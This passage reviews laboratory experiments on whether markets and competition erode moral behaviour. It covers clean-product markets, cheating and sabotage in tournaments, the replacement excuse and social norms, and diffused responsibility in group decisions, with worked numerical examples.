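Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a laboratory market in which firms could make a product cheaply, at the expense of a third party who took no part in the sale, or use a costlier method that mitigated the harm. Consumers then decided which version to buy. Both firms and consumers could therefore behave well and still trade.

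In the Swiss sessions, many firms and consumers kept choosing the clean product, which sold alongside the harmful one at a higher price. Consumers were therefore paying to avoid the harm, not merely expressing disapproval. The pattern largely held when Bartling, Weber and Yao increased competition between sellers or limited what consumers knew. If competition alone were enough to destroy moral concern, the cheaper, harmful product should have taken over the market.

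The decision rule helps to explain why a clean alternative can matter so much. Suppose, for illustration, that a product is worth 50 to a consumer, the harmful version costs 20 and the clean one costs 32. Her reservation price for causing the harm is 25. If only the harmful version is for sale, she buys it because her gain of 30 exceeds 25. Once the clean version is available, she switches because the harmful one saves her only 12.

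| What the consumer can buy | Gain from choosing the harmful product (m) | Her reservation price | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful product or nothing | 50 − 20 = 30 | 25 | Harmful product |
| Harmful or clean product | 32 − 20 = 12 | 25 | Clean product |

Her values are the same in both rows, but to an observer who saw only one market, she might seem callous in the first or considerate in the second. This is one reason the mouse experiment and the Swiss product market do not contradict each other. The mouse traders had 20 euros to gain from each death and could not get any of it in a less harmful way.

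Competition also works differently when some sellers offer a clean product. Sellers of the harmful version undercut one another, which makes it more tempting, but sellers of the clean version also compete, pushing its price down towards its cost. The temptation then depends mainly on how much more the clean method costs. Even people with modest scruples will pay a small difference, but if the difference is large, the market may behave much like one without a clean product.

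### How much the market still cost

People were nevertheless somewhat less considerate in this market than outside it. Ziegler and colleagues report that consumers in the Swiss sample made the fair choice 14 percentage points more often when deciding individually than in the market. The difference was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. An earlier version of the study, *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling and Weber, 2013), described fair behaviour in the market as "slightly lower" than in comparable individual decisions.

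The corresponding gaps in the mouse experiment were 26 and 30 points. The two experiments differ in their victims, sums of money and measures of moral behaviour, so comparing the gaps does not show that a clean product cuts moral erosion in half. The gaps point in the same direction in both experiments, but the Swiss one is too uncertain to support a stronger conclusion.

Bartling, Weber and Yao repeated the experiment in China and found that harmful production was significantly more common there than in the Swiss markets. Ziegler and colleagues describe the erosion in China as slightly greater than in Switzerland. Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others outside the market, so a difference in general concern for victims, the *a* in the decision rule, is an unlikely explanation. The Chinese participants may have felt less uneasy about causing harm in business, or they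 may have expected others to buy the cheap product. The comparison does not separate these possibilities, and two samples are too few to support broad conclusions about the two countries.

In 2019, Bartling, Valero and Weber changed the form of the externality, and the original findings held under the different versions. In another experiment, they gave some consumers higher incomes than others, and the higher incomes raised the share of socially responsible purchases. This result supports Shleifer's assumption that people act more ethically as they grow richer, at least for shoppers in a laboratory. His argument about child labour, however, depends on how factory owners respond when they lose income.

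Pigors and Rockenbach (2016) also studied socially responsible production in a laboratory market with sellers and consumers. Irlenbusch and Saxler (2019) looked at market framing and joint decision-making, two of the differences that the mouse experiment had not separated. To vary the framing, an experimenter can describe the same choice as a purchase or in neutral words.

### The replacement excuse when a clean product exists

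An owner who closes a harmful factory may only send his customers to a rival. If he can switch to a clean product instead, some customers may stay with him and pay its higher price. Each one who would otherwise have bought the harmful product now causes less harm, even if rivals are eager to sell more of it. He can still argue that too few customers will pay more, but he can test this claim about demand by putting the clean product on sale.

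A consumer's excuse depends on whether another buyer can take the harmful item she leaves behind. Ziegler and colleagues point out that Bartling, Weber and Yao; Kirchler and colleagues; and Irlenbusch and Saxler all used single-unit markets. In these markets, someone who had already bought could not take the harmful product that another consumer turned down. A consumer's choice of the clean product therefore usually made a difference, and she had little opportunity to use the excuse.

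## Cheating and sabotage when pay depends on rank, 2010 to 2022

Economists call a payment scheme a tournament when the reward depends on rank against rivals, as it often does with promotions and sports prizes. A salesperson in a tournament who reports honest figures may lose the whole monthly bonus to a colleague who inflates his, while a consumer who pays extra for a clean product gives up a little money.

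Contestants can improve their rank dishonestly by exaggerating their own results or sabotaging a rival's. In most experiments, the victims are the rivals or the experimenter who pays for the false results. These experiments therefore bear only indirectly on harm to outsiders such as the mice and the unvaccinated children, who had no part in the trades that harmed them. A rival, by contrast, competes for the same prize and may be cheating too.

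### What a lie is worth

A contestant's expected gain from cheating is the prize gap (the winner's pay minus the loser's) multiplied by the increase in her chance of winning. Suppose a firm pays 100 euros to the salesperson with the highest score and nothing to anyone else. Anna has honestly earned 50 points. She has one rival, whose score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, so her chance of winning is 50 percent. Adding ten invented points raises it to 60 percent, which increases her expected pay by 100 × 0.10 = 10 euros. Doubling the prize gap would double this gain.

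A closer contest makes the same lie more valuable. If the rival's score will fall between 30 and 70, ten extra points raise Anna's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent, which makes the lie worth 25 euros. If she knows the rival has 80 points, ten extra points are worth nothing.

With five rivals she has to beat all of them, so an honest 50 points wins with a probability of only 0.5⁵, or 3.1 percent, and 60 points with 0.6⁵, or 7.8 percent. The lie is now worth less than 5 euros. For a stronger performer, the larger field has the opposite effect:

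| Honest score | Value of ten invented points, one rival | Value of ten invented points, five rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | €10 | €0.21 |
| 50 | €10 | €4.65 |
| 80 | €10 | €26.28 |

Someone who has to decide whether to cheat before knowing her score would expect about 10 euros in both cases, averaged over all possible scores. With scores spread this evenly, extra rivals hardly change the total temptation but shift it from weak performers to strong ones.

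A piece rate, which pays a fixed sum for each unit of output, also rewards lying. At 1 euro per point, Anna would earn the same 10 euros by inventing ten points, with no rival to beat. Whether a tournament tempts people to lie more than a piece rate therefore depends on how much each scheme pays.

### Why this is not the replacement excuse

Anna profits from her lie only if it changes who wins, in which case a rival loses the prize because of her. She therefore can't argue that honesty would make no difference. A replaceable seller can make that argument, because he profits from a sale even if the harm would have happened without him. In the decision rule, a tournament raises the gain, m, while the replacement excuse depends on a high chance of replacement, r.

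Contestants can excuse their own cheating by saying that everybody cheats. If Anna's single rival also adds ten points, she wins 40 percent of the time by staying honest and 50 percent by lying. The lie is still worth 10 euros, so suspecting him doesn't change her financial incentive. But it may lower D, her discomfort at cheating, because she can tell herself that she is only restoring fair odds. If both lie, each wins as often as if both had been honest, but the firm has false sales figures.

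Both motives can be present at once. A garage that passes polluting cars in vehicle inspections can win customers from stricter garages, and its owner can also argue that the drivers would have found another lenient inspector anyway.

### Exaggerating one's own results

In *Does competition enhance performance or cheating?* (2007; journal version 2010), Schwieren and Weichselbaumer had 65 students in Barcelona solve computer mazes for 30 minutes and record how many they solved. The game had a button that solved a maze automatically, but the instructions forbade its use. Nobody checked the students' records, but a hidden program took a screenshot at every mouse click, so the researchers could later compare reported and actual results.

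In one treatment, students earned 30 cents for each maze they reported. In the other, they competed in groups of six. The student who reported the most mazes earned 1.80 euros per maze on top of the attendance fee, and the other five received only the fee. A winner who reported 28 mazes earned about 50 euros.

Cheating was about equally common in both treatments, at 37.5 percent under the piece rate and 42.4 percent in the tournament. With so few students, the margin of error on the difference is about 24 percentage points, so a considerable effect is possible. The average exaggeration rose from 1.3 to 2.9 mazes, but the difference was only marginally significant. The students did not solve more mazes when they competed.

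Cheating rose among students who solved few mazes, from 4 of 14 under the piece rate to 10 of 17 in the tournament, but fell among the better players, from 8 of 18 to 4 of 16. Women also cheated more when they competed, but this difference disappeared once Schwieren and Weichselbaumer controlled for how many mazes each person had solved. They suggest that poor players wanted to avoid embarrassment or keep some chance of winning. Alternatively, students who intended to lie may have made less effort at the mazes and so ended up among the poor players.

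Anna's example suggests that a weak player in a field of six gains almost nothing from a small lie, so embarrassment seems the more likely motive unless the lies were large. Only one student won by cheating. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer point out that top athletes and managers compete against people of nearly equal ability, so a little cheating can decide the contest. They therefore doubt that, outside the laboratory, cheating is mainly a problem of weak performers.

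Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, also paid people according to results that nobody monitored. Each participant worked under both a piece rate and a winner-takes-all tournament, then chose one of the two for a final round. The tournament increased dishonesty and reduced output when the researchers imposed the scheme. More dishonest participants were also more likely to choose the tournament.

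A profession with large prizes for the top rank could therefore contain many cheats even if competing had corrupted none of them. Random assignment removes this sorting. But other experimenters have found no sign that contests attract people inclined to cheat, so the sorting may depend on the task or on who takes part.

### Money or the wish to win

Participants in a tournament may cheat more because a lie earns more there, or because they want to beat someone. The maze experiment cannot separate these motives, because a lie could earn more in its tournament than under the piece rate. The piece rate paid 30 cents for each falsely reported maze. In the tournament, a student with an average one-in-six chance of winning could expect the same 30 cents (a sixth of 1.80 euros), plus any gain from a better chance of winning the whole sum.

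In an online experiment, Dato, Feess and Nieken kept the financial reward for lying the same in a competitive scheme and an individual one. Competition still increased lying, which they attribute to a desire to win. They also expected some people to lie less in a contest because lying would harm a rival, but the effect they found was not significant. In the decision rule, the desire to win acts like an addition to m that is not part of any payment scheme. An employer who shrinks the prize may therefore reduce cheating without eliminating it.

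*Honesty in tournaments* (Conrads, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2014) found that people competing in pairs were more honest when the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes was small. The experiment adapted a well-known test of lying from *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008), in which people roll a die in private and receive money according to the number they report. No one can prove that an individual lied, but a fair die has a known average, so a group whose reports are too high must include some liars.

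### Damaging a rival

Sabotage is hard to observe in real workplaces because people hide it. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) let participants choose it openly as a number on a screen. The participants, 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt, played in groups of one employer and three workers for 30 rounds. The worker with the highest output won the larger wage. Each worker chose a level of effort, which raised their own output, and a level of sabotage, which lowered the output of both colleagues. Both cost money, and each additional unit cost more than the last. The experimenters then added a random number between −60 and +60 to each worker's output to represent luck.

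The reasoning from Anna's case gives an exact prediction here. Near an even contest, one more unit of sabotage raises the chance of winning by 1/120, because luck can vary over a range of 120. With a prize gap of 96 experimental coins, that unit is worth 96/120 = 0.8 coins. Sabotage of *s* units cost *s*²/20 coins, so one more unit costs about *s*/10. A purely selfish worker therefore stops at *s* = 8, where the last unit costs as much as it earns. If the prize gap doubles, the worker stops at 16.

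Sabotage rose with the prize gap, but only about half as steeply as predicted. Workers committed an average of 11.0 units of sabotage in the tournaments and 5.7 when wages were fixed, even though sabotage could then only lose them money. Some may have been retaliating, since the same people met for 30 rounds. The participant in the role of employer chose the prize gap each time, so workers may have been reacting to a choice they resented as well as to the money at stake.

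These workers had chosen a neutrally labelled "number B" that reduced the output of others. In another treatment, Harbring and Irlenbusch described the situation as a workplace and called the activity sabotage, and the average level fell from 9.5 to 7.1. The payments were identical, so the name probably raised D by making the act more uncomfortable. Kirchler and colleagues' warnings to vaccine traders had no such measurable effect.

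Letting the four players exchange messages reduced sabotage further, to 4.4. Employers who could talk to their workers chose a high fixed wage almost half the time, and the workers responded with more effort. The benefit of talking disappeared in the last round, when nobody had future cooperation to protect.

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, studied a subtler form of sabotage. Eight students at a time spent 30 minutes printing letters and addressing envelopes by hand. They then counted one another's envelopes and rated their quality from 0 to 1, as did a US Postal Service letter carrier with no stake in the result. The 160 students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality, and in the tournaments the best of the eight received another 25 dollars. In one version only a supervisor's assessment affected pay, while in another the ratings given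 by the seven rivals counted too.

| Payment scheme | Envelopes finished | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted for quality by the other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament, rivals' ratings irrelevant to pay | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament, rivals' ratings count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

Under the piece rate, students were slightly generous in rating one another's work. In the tournament they undervalued it by about one envelope even when their ratings had no effect on pay, though this difference was only marginally significant. When ratings did count, the gap grew to two envelopes. Competing seems to have made students less generous even when they had nothing to gain from low ratings, which fits the desire to win that Dato and colleagues later found.

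A selfish contestant would have done best by reporting that every rival had produced nothing, but students did this in only 9 of about 280 assessments. Most preferred to mark down quality, where a harsh judgement is easier to defend than a wrong count. They were hardest on rivals who had produced more than they had. Those who stopped short of reporting zero may have felt too guilty to do so, or may only have worried that it would look absurd.

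Students also produced less when rivals could mark them down. Only 60 percent of these students expected an honest count, compared with 88 percent across all treatments, and the estimated fall in output disappeared once Carpenter and colleagues controlled for this expectation. They conclude that people stop trying when they expect others to misrepresent their work. But they asked about expectations at the end of the session, so some students may have been blaming their rivals for a poor result. The 2010 journal version retains the main conclusion that tournaments increase effort only without office politics.

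### More competition, more cheating?

Cheating and sabotage rise with the prize gap. Harbring and Irlenbusch found this for sabotage across five gaps, and Conrads and colleagues found that lies about a die roll changed in the same direction. The pattern may be different when competition intensifies in other ways, for instance when more people compete or the contest is closer.

Cartwright and Menezes (2014), in *Cheating to win*, model a workplace in which misreporting of results is most common when competition is at a medium level, and few people misreport when it is weak or very strong. They tested this in an experiment and found good support for it.

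Anna's case suggests one way such a peak could arise. Without a prize, she gains nothing by lying. With a prize and one rival, the lie is worth 10 euros, but with five rivals it is worth less than half that, because she will probably lose anyway. For someone with 80 points, however, the incentive to lie keeps growing as the number of rivals rises. Whether a whole group shows a peak depends on how many members are near the top and how much they know about their position when they decide whether to lie.

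In earlier experiments that Harbring and Irlenbusch summarise, the number of contestants had almost no effect on behaviour. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the contestants chose sabotage before they knew how lucky they would be, and the expected value of cheating then barely changes with the number of rivals. The peak in the middle remains a plausible prediction supported by one short experiment, while the effect of the prize gap is supported by evidence from different tasks and both kinds of misconduct.

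Intensity can also mean how strongly firms compete with each other. In Feltovich (2019), *The interaction between competition and unethical behaviour*, participants play firms that have no rival, a weak one or a strong one, and some of them report their production costs from a private die roll. Under the strongest competition, the cheaper firm can take the whole market. Firms without a rival also have a reason to understate their costs, since lower costs mean more profit, so removing competition does not remove the temptation to lie.

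### Does winning make people cheat later?

In *Winning a competition predicts dishonest behavior* (2016), Schurr and Ritov claimed that winners become more dishonest in a later, unrelated task. Students in Israel first competed in pairs at a test of perception. They then rolled two dice under a cup with a spyhole and took as many shekels from a packet of 12 as the dice showed. Another student got whatever they left, so anyone who took too much was taking money from a fellow student rather than from the researchers, as Schurr stressed in Scientific American's *How Winning Leads to Cheating*.

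Winners took more than 7 shekels, the average roll of two dice, while losers did not. Schurr and Ritov found no such effect when people had won by chance or met a personal goal. They suggested that beating others makes people feel entitled. If so, a firm that had just won a contest would deserve more suspicion than one that had lost.

Colman, Pulford and colleagues failed twice to reproduce Schurr and Ritov's result (*Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?*, 3 August 2022). They also criticised the original design. The baseline without a contest had only 23 participants, and Schurr and Ritov had not randomly assigned participants to the baseline or the contest. The difference between winners and losers was also ambiguous, because losing might have made people more honest.

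Colman and colleagues assigned 259 British students at random to win, lose or do the perception test without competing. They paired each competitor with one of two trained accomplices, who scored either zero or full marks. In the dice game that followed, honest players would have taken an average of 175 pence. Winners took 213, losers 204 and the control group 203, so all three groups cheated by similar amounts. A second experiment, with 275 students who reported coin tosses online, also produced no significant difference between winners, losers and two control groups.

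Small effects could still have gone undetected, because the margin of error on the difference between winners and the control group in the dice game is about 20 pence in either direction. Colman and colleagues also mention that the Israeli study had a different design, in which the leftover money went to people who had not played, and winners may have felt that these people deserved it less. If the effect depends on that detail, it has little relevance to ordinary competition. The claim that winning makes people dishonest should carry little weight until someone reproduces the effect in a large sample.

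The other possible cause is losing. Forty-five teams later tested how competition affects morality, each with its own design, and together found a small negative effect. A researcher from one of the teams reports in The Conversation's *Does competition make us less moral?* that only losers of a number-guessing game became more dishonest. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, but it came from an exploratory analysis that had not yet been replicated. Losers in Colman and colleagues' dice game took only a penny more than people who had not competed.

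Losing may matter more when people meet the same opponent again. In *Psychological constraint on unethical behavior in team-based competition* (2023), participants competed twice against the same opponent, either individually or in teams of three. Individuals who had lost the first contest behaved unethically more often than those who had won it. In teams, winners and losers did not differ significantly, and people cheated less overall. Losers in this experiment could cheat to reverse a defeat by the same rival, whereas those in Colman and colleagues' study faced a new stranger in a game of chance.

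## Social norms as a limit on the replacement excuse, 2017 to 2023

Bartling and Özdemir (2017) tested the replacement excuse directly in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, which the experiments on contests did not do. They examined whether people were more inclined to act selfishly when another participant could take the selfish action if they declined, and whether this depended on a social norm against the action.

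*If I don't buy it, someone else will*, a later experiment on consumers, lists their work among tests of the excuse outside markets. Testing it outside markets is an advantage here because the mouse experiment did not separate replaceability from competition between sellers.

### From a clear pattern to a possibility

In 2017, Bartling and Özdemir reported that participants used the replacement excuse only when no social norm classified the selfish action as immoral. In those cases, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could otherwise do so. On this account, a shopkeeper would not start selling cigarettes to children just because the shop next door does, but he might copy its confusing discounts if nobody in the trade thinks badly of them.

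Bartling and Özdemir (2023) published the journal article under the same title, basing it on a series of experiments and making a much weaker claim. They now describe their data as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear social norm can limit the effect of the excuse. They no longer state in the abstract that participants make no use of the excuse where a norm exists, and they have also dropped the statement that people do use it where no norm exists. The second omission matters just as much as the first, because a norm can only limit the excuse if the excuse has some effect without the norm.

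The abstract does not explain the change. New data may have weakened the pattern, or Bartling and Özdemir may have judged the old data by a stricter standard. Either way, the 2023 wording better reflects what they think their evidence supports. Other researchers have not always adopted this wording. In *Excuse My Behavior*, for example, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) credit the 2023 article with showing that the excuse has a limited impact, largely because of social norms.

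### Why a strong norm could make replacement irrelevant

In the decision rule, m > a(1 − r)H + D, a higher chance of replacement (r) reduces only the first term on the right. The aversion to doing the act oneself (D) remains even if someone else would certainly cause the harm otherwise. A norm that condemns the act regardless of its consequences adds to D, because breaking it brings guilt or other people's contempt even if someone else would have done the same.

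Rearranging the rule gives the chance of replacement above which a person acts:

r > 1 − (m − D)/aH

With aH at 25, as in the earlier example, the thresholds are these:

| Aversion to doing the act (D) | Acts for a gain of 10 if r exceeds | Acts for a gain of 20 if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 12 | never | 0.68 |

Suppose a norm raises D from 4 to 12. A person offered a gain of 10, who used to give in once replacement was likely enough, now refuses however likely it is. An experimenter who varied r would find no effect on this person. Bartling and Özdemir reported this pattern in 2017.

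In the last column, the norm is just as strong but the gain has doubled, and the person acts once the chance of replacement exceeds 0.68. A norm therefore rules out the excuse only as long as D is at least as large as the gain, and a null result with a few euros at stake is weak evidence of what people would do for much larger sums. People must also mind breaking the norm, not just recognise it. Ziegler and colleagues later observed traders who condemned a trade and made it anyway.

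The argument also assumes that the norm applies to the act itself. Philosophers call such an ethic deontological because it judges an act by whether it breaks a duty, while a utilitarian judges it by its consequences. If the shared view is only that one shouldn't make others worse off, a person who is certain to be replaced breaks no norm by going ahead. Her D would then fall as r rises, and the norm would offer little protection when the excuse is most tempting.

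The excuse may also change what people believe the norm is. Danzer and Holzmann split D into a personal moral cost and a social cost of breaking norms, and suggest that an excuse can lower both. In their preliminary results from a German survey, people who read that someone else might buy a polluting product believed that more of the population chose selfishly, and their view of what others find acceptable also changed. If this holds up, the excuse can weaken the norm itself, and researchers who measure the norm only in situations without an excuse may overestimate its strength.

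### What else could produce the 2017 pattern

To show that a norm blocks the excuse, an experimenter must compare two situations that differ only in the norm. This is hard to arrange because people condemn an act more strongly when it does more damage, so an act with a norm against it will often also have a larger H.

A larger H can produce the same behavior as a norm. Say a person counts the harm as a loss of 200 instead of 25, the gain is still 10, and D is zero, so no norm restrains her. If r rises from zero to 0.8, the expected harm falls from 200 to 40, which is still more than the gain, so she refuses in both cases. An observer would see that people condemn the act and that replaceability makes no difference, and might wrongly conclude that the norm was responsible.

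Making the replacement certain removes this ambiguity, provided that participants believe in the replacement. At r = 1 the harm drops out of the rule however large it is, so only D can explain a refusal. Bartling and Özdemir wrote in 2017 of a competitor who "will" step in, but in 2023 of one who "might". If participants thought there was a fair chance that nobody would replace them, they may have refused because they cared about the consequences.

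Even when replacement is certain, a refusal does not show where D comes from. Someone may refuse because others would disapprove or because of a private conviction that she would hold in any society. To isolate the norm, researchers would have to change what participants believe about other people's views while keeping the act, the payments and the victim the same. Irlenbusch and Saxler came close in 2019. *Social Norms and Market Behavior* (Riehm, Fugger and colleagues, 2021) reports that information about earlier moral behaviour prompted more of it. Combining such information with a change in r would test the hypothesis properly.

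There is a statistical problem too. Finding no significant effect in one situation and a significant effect in another does not show that the two effects differ. Take an invented experiment with 100 people in each of four groups:

| | Nobody else can act | Someone else can act | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 45% selfish | 60% selfish | 15 points | 14 points |
| Norm | 30% selfish | 37% selfish | 7 points | 13 points |

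The excuse has a significant effect in the top row but not in the bottom row. However, the two effects differ by only 8 points, and the margin of error on that difference is 19 points. The data are therefore equally compatible with a norm that blocks the excuse and with one that has no effect on it.

To show that people "do not employ" the excuse, an experimenter needs a margin of error small enough to rule out any important effect, and must compare the two effects with each other. A non-significant result alone is not enough. The 2023 wording is about as strong as a comparison that did not meet this standard would support.

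### A market that people can decline to enter

Riehm and colleagues tested an assumption behind the hypothesis, that people in a market care what others consider right and adjust their conduct to it. They did not test the hypothesis itself, because they did not vary whether traders could be replaced.

Most participants in earlier experiments were students, but Riehm and colleagues recruited theirs in late 2018 from the online panel of Payback, Germany's largest customer rebate programme. Of the 2,576 people who finished, 1,916 acted as buyers or sellers. They were on average about 51 years old, and the oldest was 95.

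Each market had roughly 300 sellers and 300 buyers. Each seller owned one coupon. If she kept it, the experimenters donated 18 euros to UNICEF, enough for 50 doses of measles vaccine. If she sold it, the buyer received 18 euros and paid her the market price, and UNICEF got nothing for it. Each participant decided once whether to enter the market. Those who entered named the lowest price they would accept or the highest they would pay, and the experimenters used these offers to set one price for everybody. Those who stayed out earned only the 2 euros for taking part.

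In the basic version, people could only enter or stay out. In the conditional version, they could also choose to stay out only if at least a certain percentage of the other participants did too. In the sanction version, each trader had an observer who could pay to reduce the trader's earnings.

| Version | Buyers who entered | Sellers who entered | All traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 39% | 40% | 39% |
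| Conditional entry | 25% | 26% | 25% |
| Sanctions | 37% | 29% | 33% |

Both overall reductions are statistically significant and came entirely from people staying out. Those who entered asked for about as much money as entrants in the basic version, though the two groups may have consisted of different kinds of people.

### Refusing if others refuse

In the conditional version, 52 percent of traders stayed out whatever others did, 24 percent entered whatever others did, and 23 percent based their decision on what others did. In this last group, the minimum share of others who had to stay out for a trader to do the same was 40 percent or less for 22 percent of traders, 50 percent for 27 percent, and 60 percent for another 27 percent.

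These conditions were easy to meet. The 52 percent who refused outright were enough for everyone who had asked for half or less. Once those people also stayed out, the total rose to about 63 percent, which was enough for those who had asked for 60 percent. In the end, 75 percent stayed out.

Most of the conditional traders would probably have entered the market if they had not had the third option. When that option was available, the share who entered unconditionally was 15 percentage points lower than the share who entered the basic market, while the share who refused unconditionally was 9 points lower than the share who refused in the basic market. With the option, most conditional traders ended up refusing because so many others did.

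Conformity makes people follow the majority, and here the majority refused to trade. Conformity could also have raised participation. If all conditional traders had entered, 47 percent would have been in the market, more than in the basic version.

Riehm and colleagues explain the choices with a model in which people do not know how moral their society is. In the model, the smallest sum a seller will accept is

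θ + γE(θ)

θ is the seller's own moral cost of trading, E(θ) is the average cost she expects others to feel, and γ measures how much she cares about that average. In the numerical example, γ is 0.65 and nobody can earn more than 18. The average cost is 7.5 in an "immoral" society and 10.5 in a "moral" one. A seller whose own cost is 12.5 needs to earn 12.5 + 0.65 × 7.5, or about 17.4, in the immoral society, so she might trade. In the moral society she needs about 19.3, which is above the maximum, so she doesn't trade. If she can't tell which society she lives in, a conditional decision lets her make the choice that suits each one.

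In this model, people feel the same discomfort about trading whether or not someone would replace them. In terms of the decision rule, Riehm and colleagues represent all of this discomfort with D and omit r. The model therefore shows how norms could influence a market, but it excludes the excuse that those norms are supposed to limit.

The conditional choices also have other explanations. Out of concern for fairness, someone may be willing to give up money for a good cause, but not while most others keep theirs. Someone who believes in the replacement excuse might also choose the third option, thinking that her refusal achieves something only if few people are ready to take her place. That reasoning would be shaky here, because if buyers and sellers drop out in equal proportion, a remaining seller is not obviously harder to replace. But participants had only a few screens of instructions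 and may not have worked this out.

The thresholds should be read with some caution because participants may have copied them from the instructions. These explained the third option with an example in which a person stays out if at least 60 percent of others do, and 60 percent was one of the two most popular answers. Riehm and colleagues also considered whether traders set conditions they never expected to be met, which would let them feel principled and still take the money. They cannot rule this out, but fewer than 5 percent of conditional traders set a threshold of 80 or 90 percent.

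### Paying to punish a trade

In the sanction version, 660 observers each received 3 euros that they could keep or spend on punishing a trader. Each euro spent cost the trader 3 euros, but only if the trade took place. Around 86 percent of observers chose to punish, and they committed an average of nearly 1.80 euros. A typical trader therefore stood to lose over 5 of the roughly 9 euros earned from a trade.

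Kirchler and colleagues' observers had been far more lenient towards students who cancelled vaccine donations. Riehm and colleagues point out that their own observers decided in advance and kept the money if the trader did not trade, so promising a harsh punishment often cost nothing. Some observers may also have resented traders for being paid more than they were. But people who described themselves as altruistic, cared about ethical consumption or thought the trade immoral were more likely to punish, which suggests that many wanted to enforce a norm.

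The threat reduced entry by only 6 points, which is small considering how much traders stood to lose. A trader who expected a fine of 5 euros should also have asked for about 5 euros more to trade, but sellers who entered asked for 9.34 euros on average, less than the 10.46 euros in the basic version. Those who expected the largest fines had probably stayed out, but the entrants do not seem to have taken the threat very seriously. If so, the people who stayed out may have been reacting both to the expected loss of money, which lowers m, and to what the observers' presence implied about the trade, which would raise D, but the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

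The fall was 11 points among sellers and 2 among buyers, but the 9-point difference is within a margin of error of about 10. As before, the fall is significant in one group and not the other, which doesn't show that the groups differ. Riehm and colleagues suspect that selling is the more shameful role, and participants did rate it as slightly more immoral than buying (3.99 against 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 7).

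Both ratings are close to the middle of the scale, so the norm against trading was much weaker than the near-unanimous norm that Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir found against taking money meant for a leprosy patient's surgery. This may be why so many people wanted to know what others would do. But the ratings are a rough measure, because participants gave their own opinions after making their decisions and had no reward for guessing the common view. Sellers also judged trading more leniently than everyone else did.

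### Are students unusual?

The total donation of 14,472 euros implies that 804 of the 962 coupons went unsold, so buyers and sellers completed 158 trades, about 17 percent of those possible. Students completed 82 to 84 percent in Kirchler and colleagues' basic auction in Innsbruck, where a trade cancelled a similar donation.

Part of this gap may reflect who took part. Older people and women were less likely to enter the German market, so young student samples may exaggerate how readily the public would trade. Education and income had no reliable effect. The procedures also differed. The Innsbruck students bargained with one another for ten periods in a room where everyone had come to trade, while the Payback members made one decision at home and could decline with a click. Without a group of students in the German market, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to the participants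 and how much to the procedures.

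## Groups in which one person's refusal may change nothing, 2020

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) tested whether people do more harm when their refusal may achieve nothing. They used the same kind of surplus mice as in the 2013 experiment. Nobody bought or sold anything, so haggling and competition between sellers cannot explain the results.

In the comparison group, 124 people each chose between 10 euros and the life of one mouse. Another 128 people decided in sixteen groups of eight, each with eight mice. Members chose at the same time, without knowing what the others did. A member who took the money earned 10 euros whatever the others chose, but if even one member took it, all eight mice died. Falk and colleagues compare this to a firing squad, in which one shot is enough to kill and a soldier who holds his fire probably changes nothing.

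Of the people deciding alone, 46.0 percent took the money, compared with 58.6 percent in the groups. The difference of 12.6 points has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is barely significant. The figures for people deciding alone exactly match those from the individual treatment of 2013, and the first version of the group study, *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes* (2013), appeared only a month after the market paper. The two papers apparently share a comparison group of 124 people. If those people happened to be unusually kind, both studies overstate their effects.

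A second experiment, with new participants, reduces that concern. In 2017, people in Bonn chose between 10 euros for themselves and a 15-euro donation to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, the charity received 120 euros only if all eight members turned down their 10 euros. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7 percent took the 10 euros, compared with 58.3 percent of those in groups.

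### Why every mouse died

All the mice in the groups died, compared with 46 percent in the comparison group. The death rate was 54 percentage points higher in the groups, although the share of people choosing harm was only 13 points higher.

A member's refusal saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse. If each member refuses with a probability of 0.54, the rate among people deciding alone, the chance that the other seven all refuse is 0.54⁷, or about 1.3 percent, and the chance that all eight refuse is 0.54⁸, or about 0.7 percent. More than 99 percent of groups would therefore kill their mice even if being in a group changed no one's choice.

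| Group size | Chance that one refusal saves the mice | Groups in which the mice die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 46% |
| 2 | 54% | 71% |
| 4 | 16% | 91% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 99.3% |

Almost all of the rise in deaths thus comes from the rule. Even with no change in behaviour, there was about an 89 percent chance that all sixteen groups would kill their mice. If the mice died only when all eight members agreed, the same 46 percent would produce deaths in only 0.2 percent of groups. The death toll therefore shows how dangerous the rule is, while the 13-point change in behaviour is the evidence about people's morals.

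The rule also makes it very expensive to save a mouse. Someone who decides alone gives up 10 euros and saves one mouse. A group member gives up 10 euros for a 1.3 percent chance of saving eight, which is about a tenth of a mouse on average, or 93 euros per mouse. At the groups' actual refusal rate, the chance of being pivotal drops to 0.2 percent and the cost rises to about 600 euros per mouse. Falk and Szech (2017) point out in an earlier version of *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* that killing gets cheaper, since the experimenters paid out an average of 5.86 euros per dead mouse in the groups, compared with 10 euros when people decided alone.

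### What participants believed

After choosing, group members estimated the probability that all seven others had refused. Half put it at 10 percent or less, but a quarter put it above 35 percent. Most greatly overestimated their influence.

These errors made the money harder to take. In the charity experiment, 87 outsiders who earned money for accurate guesses gave, on average, much the same estimates as the participants. Self-deception about the chance of replacement (r in the decision rule) does not seem to have been the main reason people took the money.

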